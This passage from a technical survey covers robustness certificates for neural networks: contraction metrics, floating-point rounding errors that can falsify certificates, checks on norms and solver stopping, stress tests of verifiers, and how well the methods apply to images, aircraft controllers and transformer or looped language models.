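| 4 | 8 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 10 | 20 | 64 s | 58 s |
| 16 | 32 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 22 | 44 | 264 s | 408 s |
| 28 | 56 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

The total time increased about 36-fold when the number of variables increased sevenfold. Sampling a boundary at a fixed spacing would take exponentially more points as the number of variables grows. The loss in this test included only invariance, so the run times do not show how hard it is to combine the guarantee with a demanding task.

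### Contraction metrics learned from data

A system may contract only if the measure of distance varies from place to place. A contraction metric assigns to each state x a symmetric matrix M(x) with positive eigenvalues, and the squared length of a small displacement v from x is v·M(x)v. Let J be the Jacobian of the closed loop and Ṁ the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. The condition

JᵀM + MJ + Ṁ + αM ⪯ 0

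then makes squared lengths shrink at rate α or faster.

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains such a metric for legged robots. One network controls the robot and learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network, needed only during training, outputs M(x), and a penalty discourages violations of the contraction condition.

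If the condition holds at every state of a region K and no trajectory leaves K, contraction theory guarantees convergence and bounds the effect of disturbances. If the eigenvalues of M lie between m and m′, and a disturbance changes the state's velocity by at most δ, the remaining error is at most (2δ/α)·√(m′/m). The factor of 2 arises because a length shrinks at half the rate of its square. The paper omits this factor, so its bound is half as large as it should be.

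ContractionPPO does not establish either premise. Its main theorem is meant to derive the condition from limits on how steep the two networks are, but the proof contains a sign error. The term αM enters the condition with a plus sign and reappears in the final bound as −α. The printed test therefore becomes easier to pass as α grows, although a larger α requires faster contraction. For the system dx/dt = x with M = 1, the test requires only α > 2, so α = 3 passes even though trajectories of this system move apart exponentially.

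Correcting the sign does not fix the theorem, because all the other terms in the bound are norms. Norms are never negative, so their sum plus a positive α cannot be negative, and the test could never succeed. The proof discards the sign of the damping, which a matrix measure keeps.

The evidence for contraction therefore comes from samples, because the penalty applies only at states the simulated robots visit. At each state, it checks only the direction from the desired state to the actual one, whereas the matrix condition covers every direction. K is the region the robots explored during training, and the paper assumes that trajectories stay in it. The theory also requires smooth dynamics, but the dynamics are not smooth when a foot strikes the ground.

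It looks effective as a training method. A four-legged robot had to hold a handstand on a moving platform without leaving a circle of radius 0.8 metres. The results table gives a failure rate of 0% over 2,500 episodes, compared with 99% for plain PPO and 20% for the best alternative, but the text of the paper gives 10%, 89% and 38%. Both sets of figures favour the new method. The real robot also stayed within the circle in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which it had not trained for. These are good empirical results, but like surviving an attack, they are evidence of robustness and not a guarantee.

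Checking the condition at sample points can prove that it holds throughout a region if it holds at each sample with enough margin and a Lipschitz bound limits how fast the condition can change between samples. The samples must cover the whole region, and a grid with ten points along each of 20 axes has 10²⁰ points. Bounding the condition over whole boxes, as the polytope method does for its sign test, avoids the grid but requires a model of the plant that a verifier can bound.

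## Checking that a certificate is valid in practice

The proofs behind the certificates assume that networks compute with real numbers, but deployed networks and most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of digits. In float32, the common 32-bit format, one operation has a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding can therefore make a certificate false even when the theorem behind it is correct. A norm estimate that is too low, a solver that stops early or a bug in the verifier can do the same.

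### Where rounding enters

If the exact lower bound on a margin is slightly negative, rounding can make it positive. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. With three digits, for example, it encloses 1/3 between 0.333 and 0.334. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples that lie within the certified radii of unaltered test images, and uses interval arithmetic in the certificate calculation as a remedy.

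*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a more extreme failure. For a toy network with tiny weights, the original implementation of GloRo returned a Lipschitz bound of 0, which would certify every input with a positive margin. The formally verified certifier returned a bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹².

Even an exactly computed bound covers only the network evaluated in real-number arithmetic, without rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved the robustness claims of a complete verifier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that a Lipschitz bound is not always loose enough to cover rounding error, even though it usually overestimates a network's sensitivity.

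Murray tested the verified certifier on three float32 image classifiers and found false certificates for all of them. These involved inputs very close to the decision boundary and radii of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual ℓ2 radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger without changing the Lipschitz constants, and with little loss of accuracy. For networks altered this way, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 MNIST certificates and 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates at the usual radii. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an ordinary float32 network, but an auditor who receives the weights from someone else cannot assume they are unaltered.

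Whether a certificate holds can also depend on the hardware, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 1 − 1000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, since 1001 rounds to 1000, but 1000 − 1000 + 1 gives 1. The order can change with the processor, the software library or the number of inputs processed together. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that interval bounds computed in one order may exclude results computed in another, and none of the verifiers they tested covered every order and precision. Interval bounds cover the deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules.

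### A margin rule that allows for rounding

Rounding can make a floating-point network's outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so the network has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray uses the Lipschitz constant of the same network in exact arithmetic and bounds the rounding error separately.

Let m be the exact margin over one rival class, m̂ the margin that the deployed network computes, and L a Lipschitz constant for the margin itself. Suppose m̂ and m differ by at most E₀ at the original input u, and by at most E₁ anywhere within distance ε of it. Then for every v in that ball,

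m̂(v) ≥ m(v) − E₁ ≥ m(u) − Lε − E₁ ≥ m̂(u) − E₀ − Lε − E₁.

The deployed network therefore keeps its prediction throughout the ball if, for every rival,

m̂(u) > Lε + E₀ + E₁.

To find E₀ and E₁, the method tracks the error through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by at most roughly the layer's norm and adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The method also checks that no number exceeds the largest value the format can hold.

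The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified, whether or not the predicted class is correct. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in float64, a more precise format, to measure the rounding error at u and the size of the hidden values instead of assuming worst-case values.

| Data set | ℓ2 radius | Real arithmetic | Float32 | Float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
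| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| EMNIST-ByClass, characters | 0.3 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 0.1 | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

CIFAR-10 loses many certificates mainly because its inputs are large relative to the certified radius. The rounding bound grows with the norm of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 but only 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass, even though the two classifiers have the same architecture. The main drawback is the lost certificates rather than the running time, since certification took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop.

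The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, because the relative error per operation can reach 2⁻¹¹, so the worst-case error of a sum of 3,072 products is about 1.5 times the sum of their absolute values.

Methods that bound neurons individually can lose more certified accuracy when they account for rounding. One such method, GPUPoly, encloses activation functions between lines, as CROWN does. In a second EMNIST test, it proved 54.5% of images both robust and correctly classified when Murray ignored float32 rounding, but only 0.7% when most of that rounding was included. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound with depth and width.

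Murray's theorem assumes standard rounding after every operation, so it does not cover processors that combine several operations into one. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

### Layer norms must be bounded from above

A Lipschitz certificate also depends on the norm ‖W‖₂ of each weight matrix W. Luo and colleagues describe power iteration as the standard way to estimate this norm. The method starts with a random vector v of length 1 and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, rescaled to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and ‖Wv‖ approaches ‖W‖₂. Because ‖W‖₂ is the largest value of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors of length 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high.

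The estimate can also seem to have converged when it has not. For W = diag(2, 1.9) and a start in the direction (0.1, 1), the first estimate is 1.901. Five steps raise it only to 1.903, still 5% below the true norm of 2. If the estimates for 20 layers were all 5% too low, their product would be 36% of the true product, and the certified radius would be 2.8 times the radius that the product rule gives with the true norms. The calculation would not prove that the network is robust at that larger radius, although it might be, because the product rule is often loose.

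The same error affects networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Dividing a matrix by 95% of its norm leaves a norm of 1.05, and 20 such layers could together have a constant of 2.8. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the CPL layer, computes each layer's norm with 100 power iterations before the network is used. The result is probably accurate, but *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) points out that certificates need a guaranteed upper bound, which power iteration does not provide.

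Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, developed it as a fast replacement for power iteration. It starts with A₀ = W and computes

Aₖ₊₁ = AₖᵀAₖ.

Each step squares the ℓ2 norm. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm, so

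‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖Aₖ‖_F^(1/2ᵏ)

for every k. For W = diag(2, 1), the bounds are 2.236 at the start, 2.031 after one step and 2.001 after two. Stopping early makes the bound looser but leaves it valid.

Rounding can also introduce errors into Gram iteration. The verified certifier avoids these errors by using exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs the large matrix products in float64 and adds a bound on their rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for the whole network, and the results agreed with the exact method to within a few parts in 10¹¹.

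### When the solver stops early

An implicit network has another source of error, because its solver stops after finitely many steps. Suppose the iteration contracts with a factor q below 1. Let x* be the exact solution, x the state before the last step, x⁺ the state after it, and s the size of that step, ‖x⁺ − x‖. Then

‖x⁺ − x*‖ ≤ q‖x − x*‖ ≤ q(s + ‖x⁺ − x*‖).

Moving the last term to the left gives

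‖x⁺ − x*‖ ≤ qs/(1 − q).

The averaged iteration for the two-neuron network has contraction factor q = 0.6. If its last step has size 0.001, the remaining error is at most 0.0015. The embedding has the same contraction factor, so a verifier that stops there must lower every lower limit and raise every upper limit by 0.0015.

The bound on the remaining error can be exact. In the earlier one-neuron example, x = ReLU(0.5x + 1), the fourth step went from 1.75 to 1.875, a change of 0.125. Since q is 0.5, the bound is also 0.125, which is the distance from 1.875 to the solution, 2. A verifier that reported 1.875 as the upper limit would exclude the true state.

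A solver can still be far from the solution when its last step is small. If the contraction factor q is 0.99 and the last step s is 0.001, the error bound qs/(1 − q) is 0.099. If the norm has unequal weights ηᵢ, this formula bounds the weighted error, so the limits on neuron i must move by ηᵢqs/(1 − q). If rounding changes each step by at most r, the bound becomes (qs + r)/(1 − q).

The deployed network's solver also stops early, so its state differs from the exact solution that the certificate describes. If it uses the same iteration and stopping rule, the limits have to move by another 0.0015. In the earlier example, where the score difference was x₂, the lower limit of 0.636 would fall to 0.633, which is still well above zero.

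The formula applies only to steps of an iteration that contracts by q. A faster solver may take small steps for other reasons, so one can take a single averaged step from its final state and use the size of that step as s.

Another check, which does not use q, widens the computed box slightly and applies one averaged embedding step to it, rounding outwards. If the resulting box lies inside the widened one, the averaged iteration of the original network cannot leave the widened box for any permitted input. If the network also has a unique solution and this iteration converges to it, the widened box contains that solution.

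### Testing verifiers on networks known to be robust

A verifier based on correct formulas can still contain programming errors. One way to find them is to run the verifier on problems with known answers, but most competition benchmarks lack known answers. In a May 2026 stress test, Troxell and colleagues built 225 problems that are robust by design and ran five verifiers on them, using a 32-core server and a limit of 600 seconds per problem.

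The problems come from nine constructions. One computes the distance to the nearest adversarial example and sets the radius just below it. Another starts with a layer that maps the whole input box to a single point. In each coordinate, the function

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

equals t for every x between a and b. Whatever network follows, its output is therefore constant over the box.

A third construction uses contraction. It passes the input through D convolutional blocks, each with an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most λ < 1. An optional first stage has constant L₀, which is 1 if there is no such stage. The resulting features F then satisfy

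‖F(v) − F(u)‖∞ ≤ L₀λᴰ‖v − u‖∞.

The correct class has the score Γ + w·(F(v) − F(u)), and all other scores are 0. Within the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the correct score can fall by at most ‖w‖₁L₀λᴰε, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w. The network is therefore robust if

Γ > ‖w‖₁L₀λᴰε.

With ten blocks, λ = 0.9, L₀ = 1, ‖w‖₁ = 10 and ε = 0.02, the right side is about 0.07.

All five verifiers proved all 50 contractive problems, in average times from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT. Without the first stage, even plain interval propagation can prove these problems, because it never widens a range by more than a factor of the layer's ℓ∞ norm. The problems are therefore a good test of whether a verifier is implemented correctly, but a weak test of its precision.

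| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly called non-robust | Timed out or undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The paper's separate counts for each construction add up to 105 proofs for nnenum, not 102, but match the table for the other tools.

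In most failures, the tool failed to find a proof, and different tools failed on different problems. PyRAT proved all 14 problems built from pairs of neurons that are never both off, while Marabou proved only two. On 22 networks with polynomial activations, α,β-CROWN proved 16 and PyRAT proved none.

The eight wrong "non-robust" answers do not certify anything false. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerances, which can matter when the radius is 99.9% of the exact limit. A user can check such an answer by running the reported counterexample through the network.

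A false proof is the most serious failure, and a test set containing only robust problems cannot reveal one. So Troxell and colleagues also built problems with a radius just above the exact limit, and found that one verifier certified some non-robust networks as robust. A proof has to exclude every rival class, but the faulty routine returned only the result for the last class it checked. The developers have since corrected the routine. Troxell and colleagues do not name the tool.

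Not all the robustness labels are mathematically proven. For the 22 polynomial networks, the researchers searched numerically for the decision boundary from 50 starting points and kept a problem if the search found no crossing. This is strong evidence, but the search could miss a crossing. The labels for the 31 problems based on an exact radius depend on the accuracy of a numerical solver, which matters most when the chosen radius is close to the limit.

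### Attacks and other consistency checks

A deterministic certificate is wrong if an attack finds an input inside the certified radius that the network assigns to a different class. The auditor should confirm that this input lies in the permitted set and test it on the deployed network, with the number format and hardware used in deployment. A certificate based on random noise applies to the classifier averaged over that noise and allows a stated probability of error, so one counterexample does not show that the procedure is wrong.

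An attack that finds no counterexample does not prove that a certificate is valid. Murray's search at the usual radii found no counterexamples for the ordinary networks, but a different search found false certificates for the same networks at tiny radii.

Certificates should be compared with attack results image by image. A method could certify 60% of images while 70% keep their predicted label under attack, and still be wrong if some of the certified images are among the 30% whose label the attack changed.

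Several other checks take little computation:

- The norm of the gradient at any sampled input must not exceed the claimed Lipschitz constant, if both use matching norms.
- The output at any permitted input must lie inside the reported range.
- Solutions reported for an implicit network must satisfy its equations, a check that exposed the wrong interval figures in the two-neuron example.

Like a failed attack, passing these checks does not prove that the certificate is valid.

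### What a report must state

A reader can audit a certificate only if the report gives:

- the exact network and the property proved, including whether the proof covers the network itself or an averaged version;
- the norm, the radius, the scale of the inputs and the test inputs used;
- the method and software version, with the source of any Lipschitz constant and whether it is a guaranteed upper bound;
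- the number format, rounding method and hardware that the proof covers, and those used in deployment;
- for an implicit network, the condition that guarantees a unique solution, the contraction factor, the stopping rule and the allowance for the remaining error;
- the numbers of proved, refuted and undecided inputs, with the time limit;
- the attacks tried on the same inputs and, for a method based on sampling, the number of samples and the probability of error.

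## Deciding where the methods apply

A valid certificate is useful only if its perturbation set contains the changes the system will encounter. Contraction helps if the system has a state that should settle. The proof must also be feasible at the network's size. Image classifiers, controllers and language models differ in all three respects.

### Image changes outside a pixel ball

ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls suit sensor noise and faint deliberate changes, but they do not suit rotation. On an image of 28×28 pixels, a rotation of 4° moves points near the edge by about 14 × 0.07 ≈ 1 pixel. A pixel beside a pen stroke can then go from black to white, which is an ℓ∞ change of 1. No useful ball is that large.

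But rotation has only one parameter, the angle, and a verifier can work through its range in small steps. Suppose no pixel changes by more than 0.3 per degree. The verifier can take 301 rotated copies of the image, from −30° to 30° in steps of 0.2°, and certify each at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.031. Every angle in the range is within 0.1° of some copy, so its image differs from that copy by at most 0.03 per pixel. If all 301 certificates give the same class, the network assigns that class at every angle in the range. The network can be as large as the pixel verifier can handle, but the transformation can have only a few parameters. Adding two directions of shift and a change of size, with 301 values each, would require about 8 billion certificates.

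Randomized smoothing can also add noise to a parameter, such as brightness, instead of to each pixel independently. For brightness, the method draws one random number for each copy of the image, with standard deviation σ, adds it to every pixel, and takes the majority vote as before. A brightness change of b moves the centre of this noise by b, so the earlier proof certifies changes of up to σΦ⁻¹(p) in either direction. With σ = 0.2 and a vote share p of at least 0.9, that is 0.26, or 65 grey levels. Independent noise on the pixels of a 32×32 colour image guaranteed only 1.5 grey levels at a similar σ, because it had to protect against every pattern of change.

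The brightness proof requires successive changes to add up exactly, which fails if the camera cuts off values at black or white. Rotation has a similar problem because each rotation of a digital image interpolates between pixels, so rotating by 10° and then 5° does not give quite the same image as rotating by 15°. A proof for rotation must also bound this difference.

Weather is harder because the perturbation set depends on a model of the weather. A simple model of fog mixes the image u with a uniform white image w:

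v = (1 − t)u + tw.

Since the fogged pixel value v is an affine function of the fog density t, a verifier can treat the fog formula as an extra first layer with one input. At t = 0.3 a black pixel rises by 0.3, far beyond the usual ℓ∞ radii, but the verification problem is still one-dimensional. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so this certificate would cover only the formula, not a real foggy road. An engineer would need separate evidence that the formula resembles the weather on the route.

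Contraction has no natural role in most image classifiers, because a single image has no dynamics. It matters if the designer has chosen an implicit network, but experiments with the embedding network used at most 100 neurons, on MNIST. Lipschitz-1 classifiers have reached two billion parameters without contraction. Brau and colleagues also cite recent networks that use the Lipschitz approach to classify every pixel of a medical image, rather than the image as a whole, with a robustness guarantee.

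### Controllers and collision avoidance

A controller often has few inputs, and their errors have physical units. If a sensor measures distance to within 100 feet and bearing to within one degree, the right perturbation set is a box with those half-widths. A single radius can hide large differences between the inputs. If each input is scaled by its full range, 360° for bearing and 60,000 feet for distance, then ε = 0.01 allows errors of 3.6° and 600 feet.

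The ACAS Xu networks from the verification competition advise an aircraft how to avoid an intruder. Their five inputs are the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the two speeds. They can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no action because there is no conflict. One of the properties first posed with the exact solver Reluplex is that the network must not report that there is no conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

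This property covers a whole region of encounters and allows the advice to vary within it. A robustness certificate would require the advice to stay constant around each point. That cannot hold at every point, because the advice has to switch from left to right somewhere. The region property is therefore better for this kind of safety question, and the same verifiers can prove it.

With five inputs, a proof can also cover the entire operating range. Cutting each input range into 20 parts gives 3.2 million boxes, which is a large but manageable number to check. An image has too many inputs for this approach, so image certificates cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen examples.

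Collision avoidance dynamics are not naturally contractive. Two copies of an aircraft that fly the same straight course 100 feet apart stay 100 feet apart instead of converging. If their headings differ by 1° at 800 feet per second, the distance between them grows by about 280 feet in 20 seconds. If they start on opposite sides of a boundary where the network's advice changes from left to right, they turn in opposite directions. Proving that aircraft avoid a collision requires a reachability analysis of the network and the aircraft together, not just separate verification of each piece of advice.

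Contraction suits tasks in which the designer wants errors to die out, such as holding an altitude, keeping a vehicle's place in a platoon or estimating a hidden state. The choice of distance metric can decide whether the method works. When Zinage and colleagues replaced the learned metric for their simulated four-legged robot with a fixed one, M = I, the reported failure rate rose from 0% to 100%.

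### Systems that must remember

Any system with two stable states for the same input, such as a latch, cannot contract globally. Another example is a robot that has chosen to pass an obstacle on the left and must not return to an undecided state.

The limit holds for any measure of distance, including one that varies from place to place. If a curve joins the two stable states and every point on it follows the dynamics, contraction would shrink the curve's length towards zero. But its two ends never move, so the curve must stretch somewhere between them, where the points leading to one state meet those leading to the other.

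Contraction can still hold on each side of this dividing region. Consider

dx/dt = −x + 2·tanh(x) + w,

where w is a disturbance. With w = 0 the stable states are about 1.91 and −1.91. The slope of the right-hand side is +1 at x = 0, so nearby states separate there. For x ≥ 1.5 the slope is at most −0.64, so that region contracts. At x = 1.5 the rate of change without the disturbance is 0.31, so no disturbance smaller than 0.31 can push the state out of the region. With |w| ≤ 0.1, the earlier error bound then says that the state ends up within 0.1/0.64 ≈ 0.16 of 1.91.

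In the same example, the restoring rate between 0 and 1.91 is greatest at x = 0.88, where it equals 0.53. If the state starts above 0.88 and the disturbance w stays below 0.53 in magnitude, the state stays above 0.88 and the stored bit is preserved, however long the disturbance lasts. A sustained negative disturbance stronger than 0.53 flips the bit.

A designer can also require contraction only in the remaining variables while the discrete choice is fixed. Suppose a switch can multiply the error by at most 5, and the error decays as e^(−2t) between switches. If the switches are always more than ln(5)/2 ≈ 0.8 time units apart, the error shrinks over each cycle. This argument assumes that the disturbed system makes the same switches at the same times as the undisturbed one. Proving that requires a separate margin on the switching rule.

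Slow contraction may be enough if the task needs a long but not permanent memory. In the system x⁺ = 0.99x + u, the effect of an input takes 69 steps to halve. The system also amplifies a constant input error by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so longer memory brings a weaker guarantee. Alternatively, the model can receive a window of past inputs directly. Buehlmaier's *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a 2019 result by Miller and Hardt that feedforward models can approximate contracting recurrent ones. This result implies that global contraction limits a recurrent model to roughly the kind of finite memory that such a window provides.

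### Text has no small pixel-like changes

A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector called an embedding. A verifier could draw a ball around each embedding, but if the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token's embedding, the ball contains no text other than the original.

More meaningful sets permit synonyms or a limited number of edits. These sets are finite, but they grow so quickly that testing every variant is feasible only in the smallest cases. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6²⁰ variants, about 4 × 10¹⁵. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, one substitution gives 5 million variants and two give about 10¹³.

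A Lipschitz bound can replace this enumeration if it measures distance in edits. According to Brau and colleagues, Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound each layer's Lipschitz constant using an extension of the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. One evaluation of the network then certifies a number of edits. A radius of 2.7, for example, would cover any two edits. The certificate would treat inserting "not" like any other edit, even though this often should change the answer. An edit count therefore suits a spam filter facing misspelt words better than it suits a question-answering system.

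### Why transformers are difficult to bound

Most current language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. For each token, attention computes a weighted average over the tokens in the sequence, with weights that grow exponentially with the dot products between the tokens' vectors. Brau and colleagues cite the proof by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs.

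Three tokens, each a single number, are enough to see this. Let them be 0, R and −R, with all weight matrices equal to 1. All the dot products with the first token are zero, so its weights are equal and its output is 0. Now change the first token to a small number s. The weight of R rises and that of −R falls, and to first order the output becomes

(1/3 + 2R²/3)s.

The amplification is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so no constant covers every R.

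Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. Transformers usually keep tokens bounded with layer normalisation, which subtracts each token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. But when the standard deviation is small, this division is itself very sensitive to changes in the input. When Buehlmaier shrank the input to the normalisation in a small transformer block by up to a factor of about 300, the block's local Lipschitz constant ranged from 0.24 to 981.

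One remedy is to change the architecture. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, which gives a Lipschitz constant, though Brau and colleagues note that the bound worsens as the text gets longer. LipsFormer replaces attention, normalisation and the residual connections with versions designed to be Lipschitz. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer does not constrain the weight matrices during training. LipsFormer's official code may also make a bound impossible, because one of its normalisation steps sets to zero the small constant that prevents division by zero.

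Newhouse and colleagues constrained the weight matrices throughout training and removed layer normalisation. Their 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 correctly predicted 21.2% of next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, even a margin of 1,000 would give a certified radius smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁰.

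The true constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the enormous bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. This suggests that the layers' worst cases do not occur together on real text, but it does not prove it, just as a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. A smaller model, with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2, correctly predicted 60% of the tokens in Shakespeare's text. So a tight bound is possible at small scale, but the obstacle to wider use is the loss of accuracy on internet text.

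The same difficulty arises with image transformers. *LipShiFT* (2025) lists only one other transformer-based design, CertViT, in its comparison of Lipschitz-certified image classifiers. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. General verifiers handle some transformers, but the transformers in the 2026 competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

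### Stability in looped language models

Looped transformers look like the natural place for contraction in language modelling. They apply one block of layers repeatedly to a hidden state, as the solver of an implicit network does, and can spend more passes on harder problems. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one pass as

h⁺ = Āh + B̄e + R(h, e),

where h is the hidden state, e the embedded text and R the nonlinear part of the block. Earlier designs left Ā unconstrained or set it to the identity. Parcae makes Ā diagonal with entries between 0 and 1.

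This constraint made training far more reliable. Parcae converged at all five learning rates tested, while the baseline design converged only at the lowest. Prairie and colleagues scaled Parcae to 1.3 billion parameters. But the constraint applies only to the linear part, so the full pass need not be a contraction. The result also doesn't show how changing a word in the prompt would affect the model.

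Buehlmaier distinguishes between different properties that "stable" can mean. In a similar model, normalisation keeps the nonlinear update below some size B, so if the largest entry of Ā is ρ, the state eventually stays within about B/(1 − ρ). A bounded state may still never settle, and some randomly initialised models had not settled after 20,000 passes. When the state did settle and all entries of Ā were equal, a small disturbance could still grow in one pass before eventually dying out.

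The matrix

[ 0.9 , 5 ; 0 , 0.9 ]

behaves this way. Both its eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually decays. Yet a disturbance in the second coordinate appears five times as large in the first after one step and about 19 times as large after nine. Weighting the coordinates can turn the matrix into a contraction in ℓ∞, but the weights must differ by a factor of more than 50. A certificate in the ordinary norm has to pay for that factor, so local stability can coexist with a very poor sensitivity bound.

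Even a state that settles may hold the wrong answer. One of Buehlmaier's trained models gave the right answer only within a few passes of its training depth, and no longer gave it by the time the state had settled. These experiments used hidden states of at most 32 components, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does in large models.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models vary too, with some architectures settling and others not. In Parcae-style models trained with 8 passes on average, setting the linear part's spectral radius to exactly 1 made the state keep growing, and prediction worsened outside the range of passes used in training. Tokens within a single text also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that in Huginn, a looped language model, later tokens can settle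 before earlier ones, and a token's position is only weakly related to when it settles (correlation 0.14). The average change between passes could therefore be small while some tokens are still changing. It remains an open question which features of the training schedule make a model settle, according to *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026).

The memory objection also applies to a loop that receives the prompt only as its starting state. If the loop is contracting, it gives every prompt the same answer. Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that almost all such loops that are not globally contracting have only countably many fixed points, so the prompt can only select one of them. Feeding the input back in at every pass, which Labovich calls recall, removes this limit. An implicit network already does this through the term Bu, so contraction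 erases the starting guess but preserves the input's influence.

In Labovich's experiments, networks without recall were trained on a running-sum task with 32-bit sequences and tested on 512-bit sequences, and they scored 0% in every configuration. They did better on chess and sudoku, where the input size stays the same, but never came close to the networks with recall on the harder problems.

Recall preserves the prompt, but the loop may also need to keep intermediate results. Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rotate the Loop* that unequal shrinking damages these results. If Ā = diag(0.9, 0.5), ten passes leave 35% of the first component but only 0.1% of the second, so all stored vectors end up pointing almost the same way. Multiplying both components by 0.9 and rotating the vectors also guarantees contraction, but it preserves the angles between them. Zemtsov and colleagues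 let separate groups of components rotate and shrink at different rates.

One test required combining 128 permutations of five objects. With 32 passes, accuracy on the final result was 69% with Parcae's diagonal matrix and 89% with the best grouping, though some other groupings did worse than the diagonal matrix. A model can therefore have a contractive linear part and still have useful memory.

None of these results is a robustness certificate, because they concern repeated processing of one fixed text. For example, the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + 1000u converges for every fixed u, but changing u by 0.01 shifts the value it converges to by 20. A certificate for a looped model would need a contraction rate for the whole block, including attention, over a region that the state cannot leave. It would also need a bound on how much an edit to the text can change the block's output.

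### Standards and use in service

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. A general methodology cannot determine the right perturbation set for a particular camera or aircraft, so whoever applies it has to justify the set they choose.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and to verify the trained model's stability and robustness. Certificates can contribute directly to this verification when a network has five physical inputs and boxes can cover the whole domain. For a camera-based system, certificates around test images leave most of the domain uncovered, so the applicant needs other evidence for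 weather, lighting and unfamiliar scenes.

Contraction-based certificates are further from practical use. Revay, Barbara, Harapanahalli, Zinage and their colleagues describe no system in regular service that relies on one. The closest example is the four-legged robot, which performed in a test arena at Caltech.
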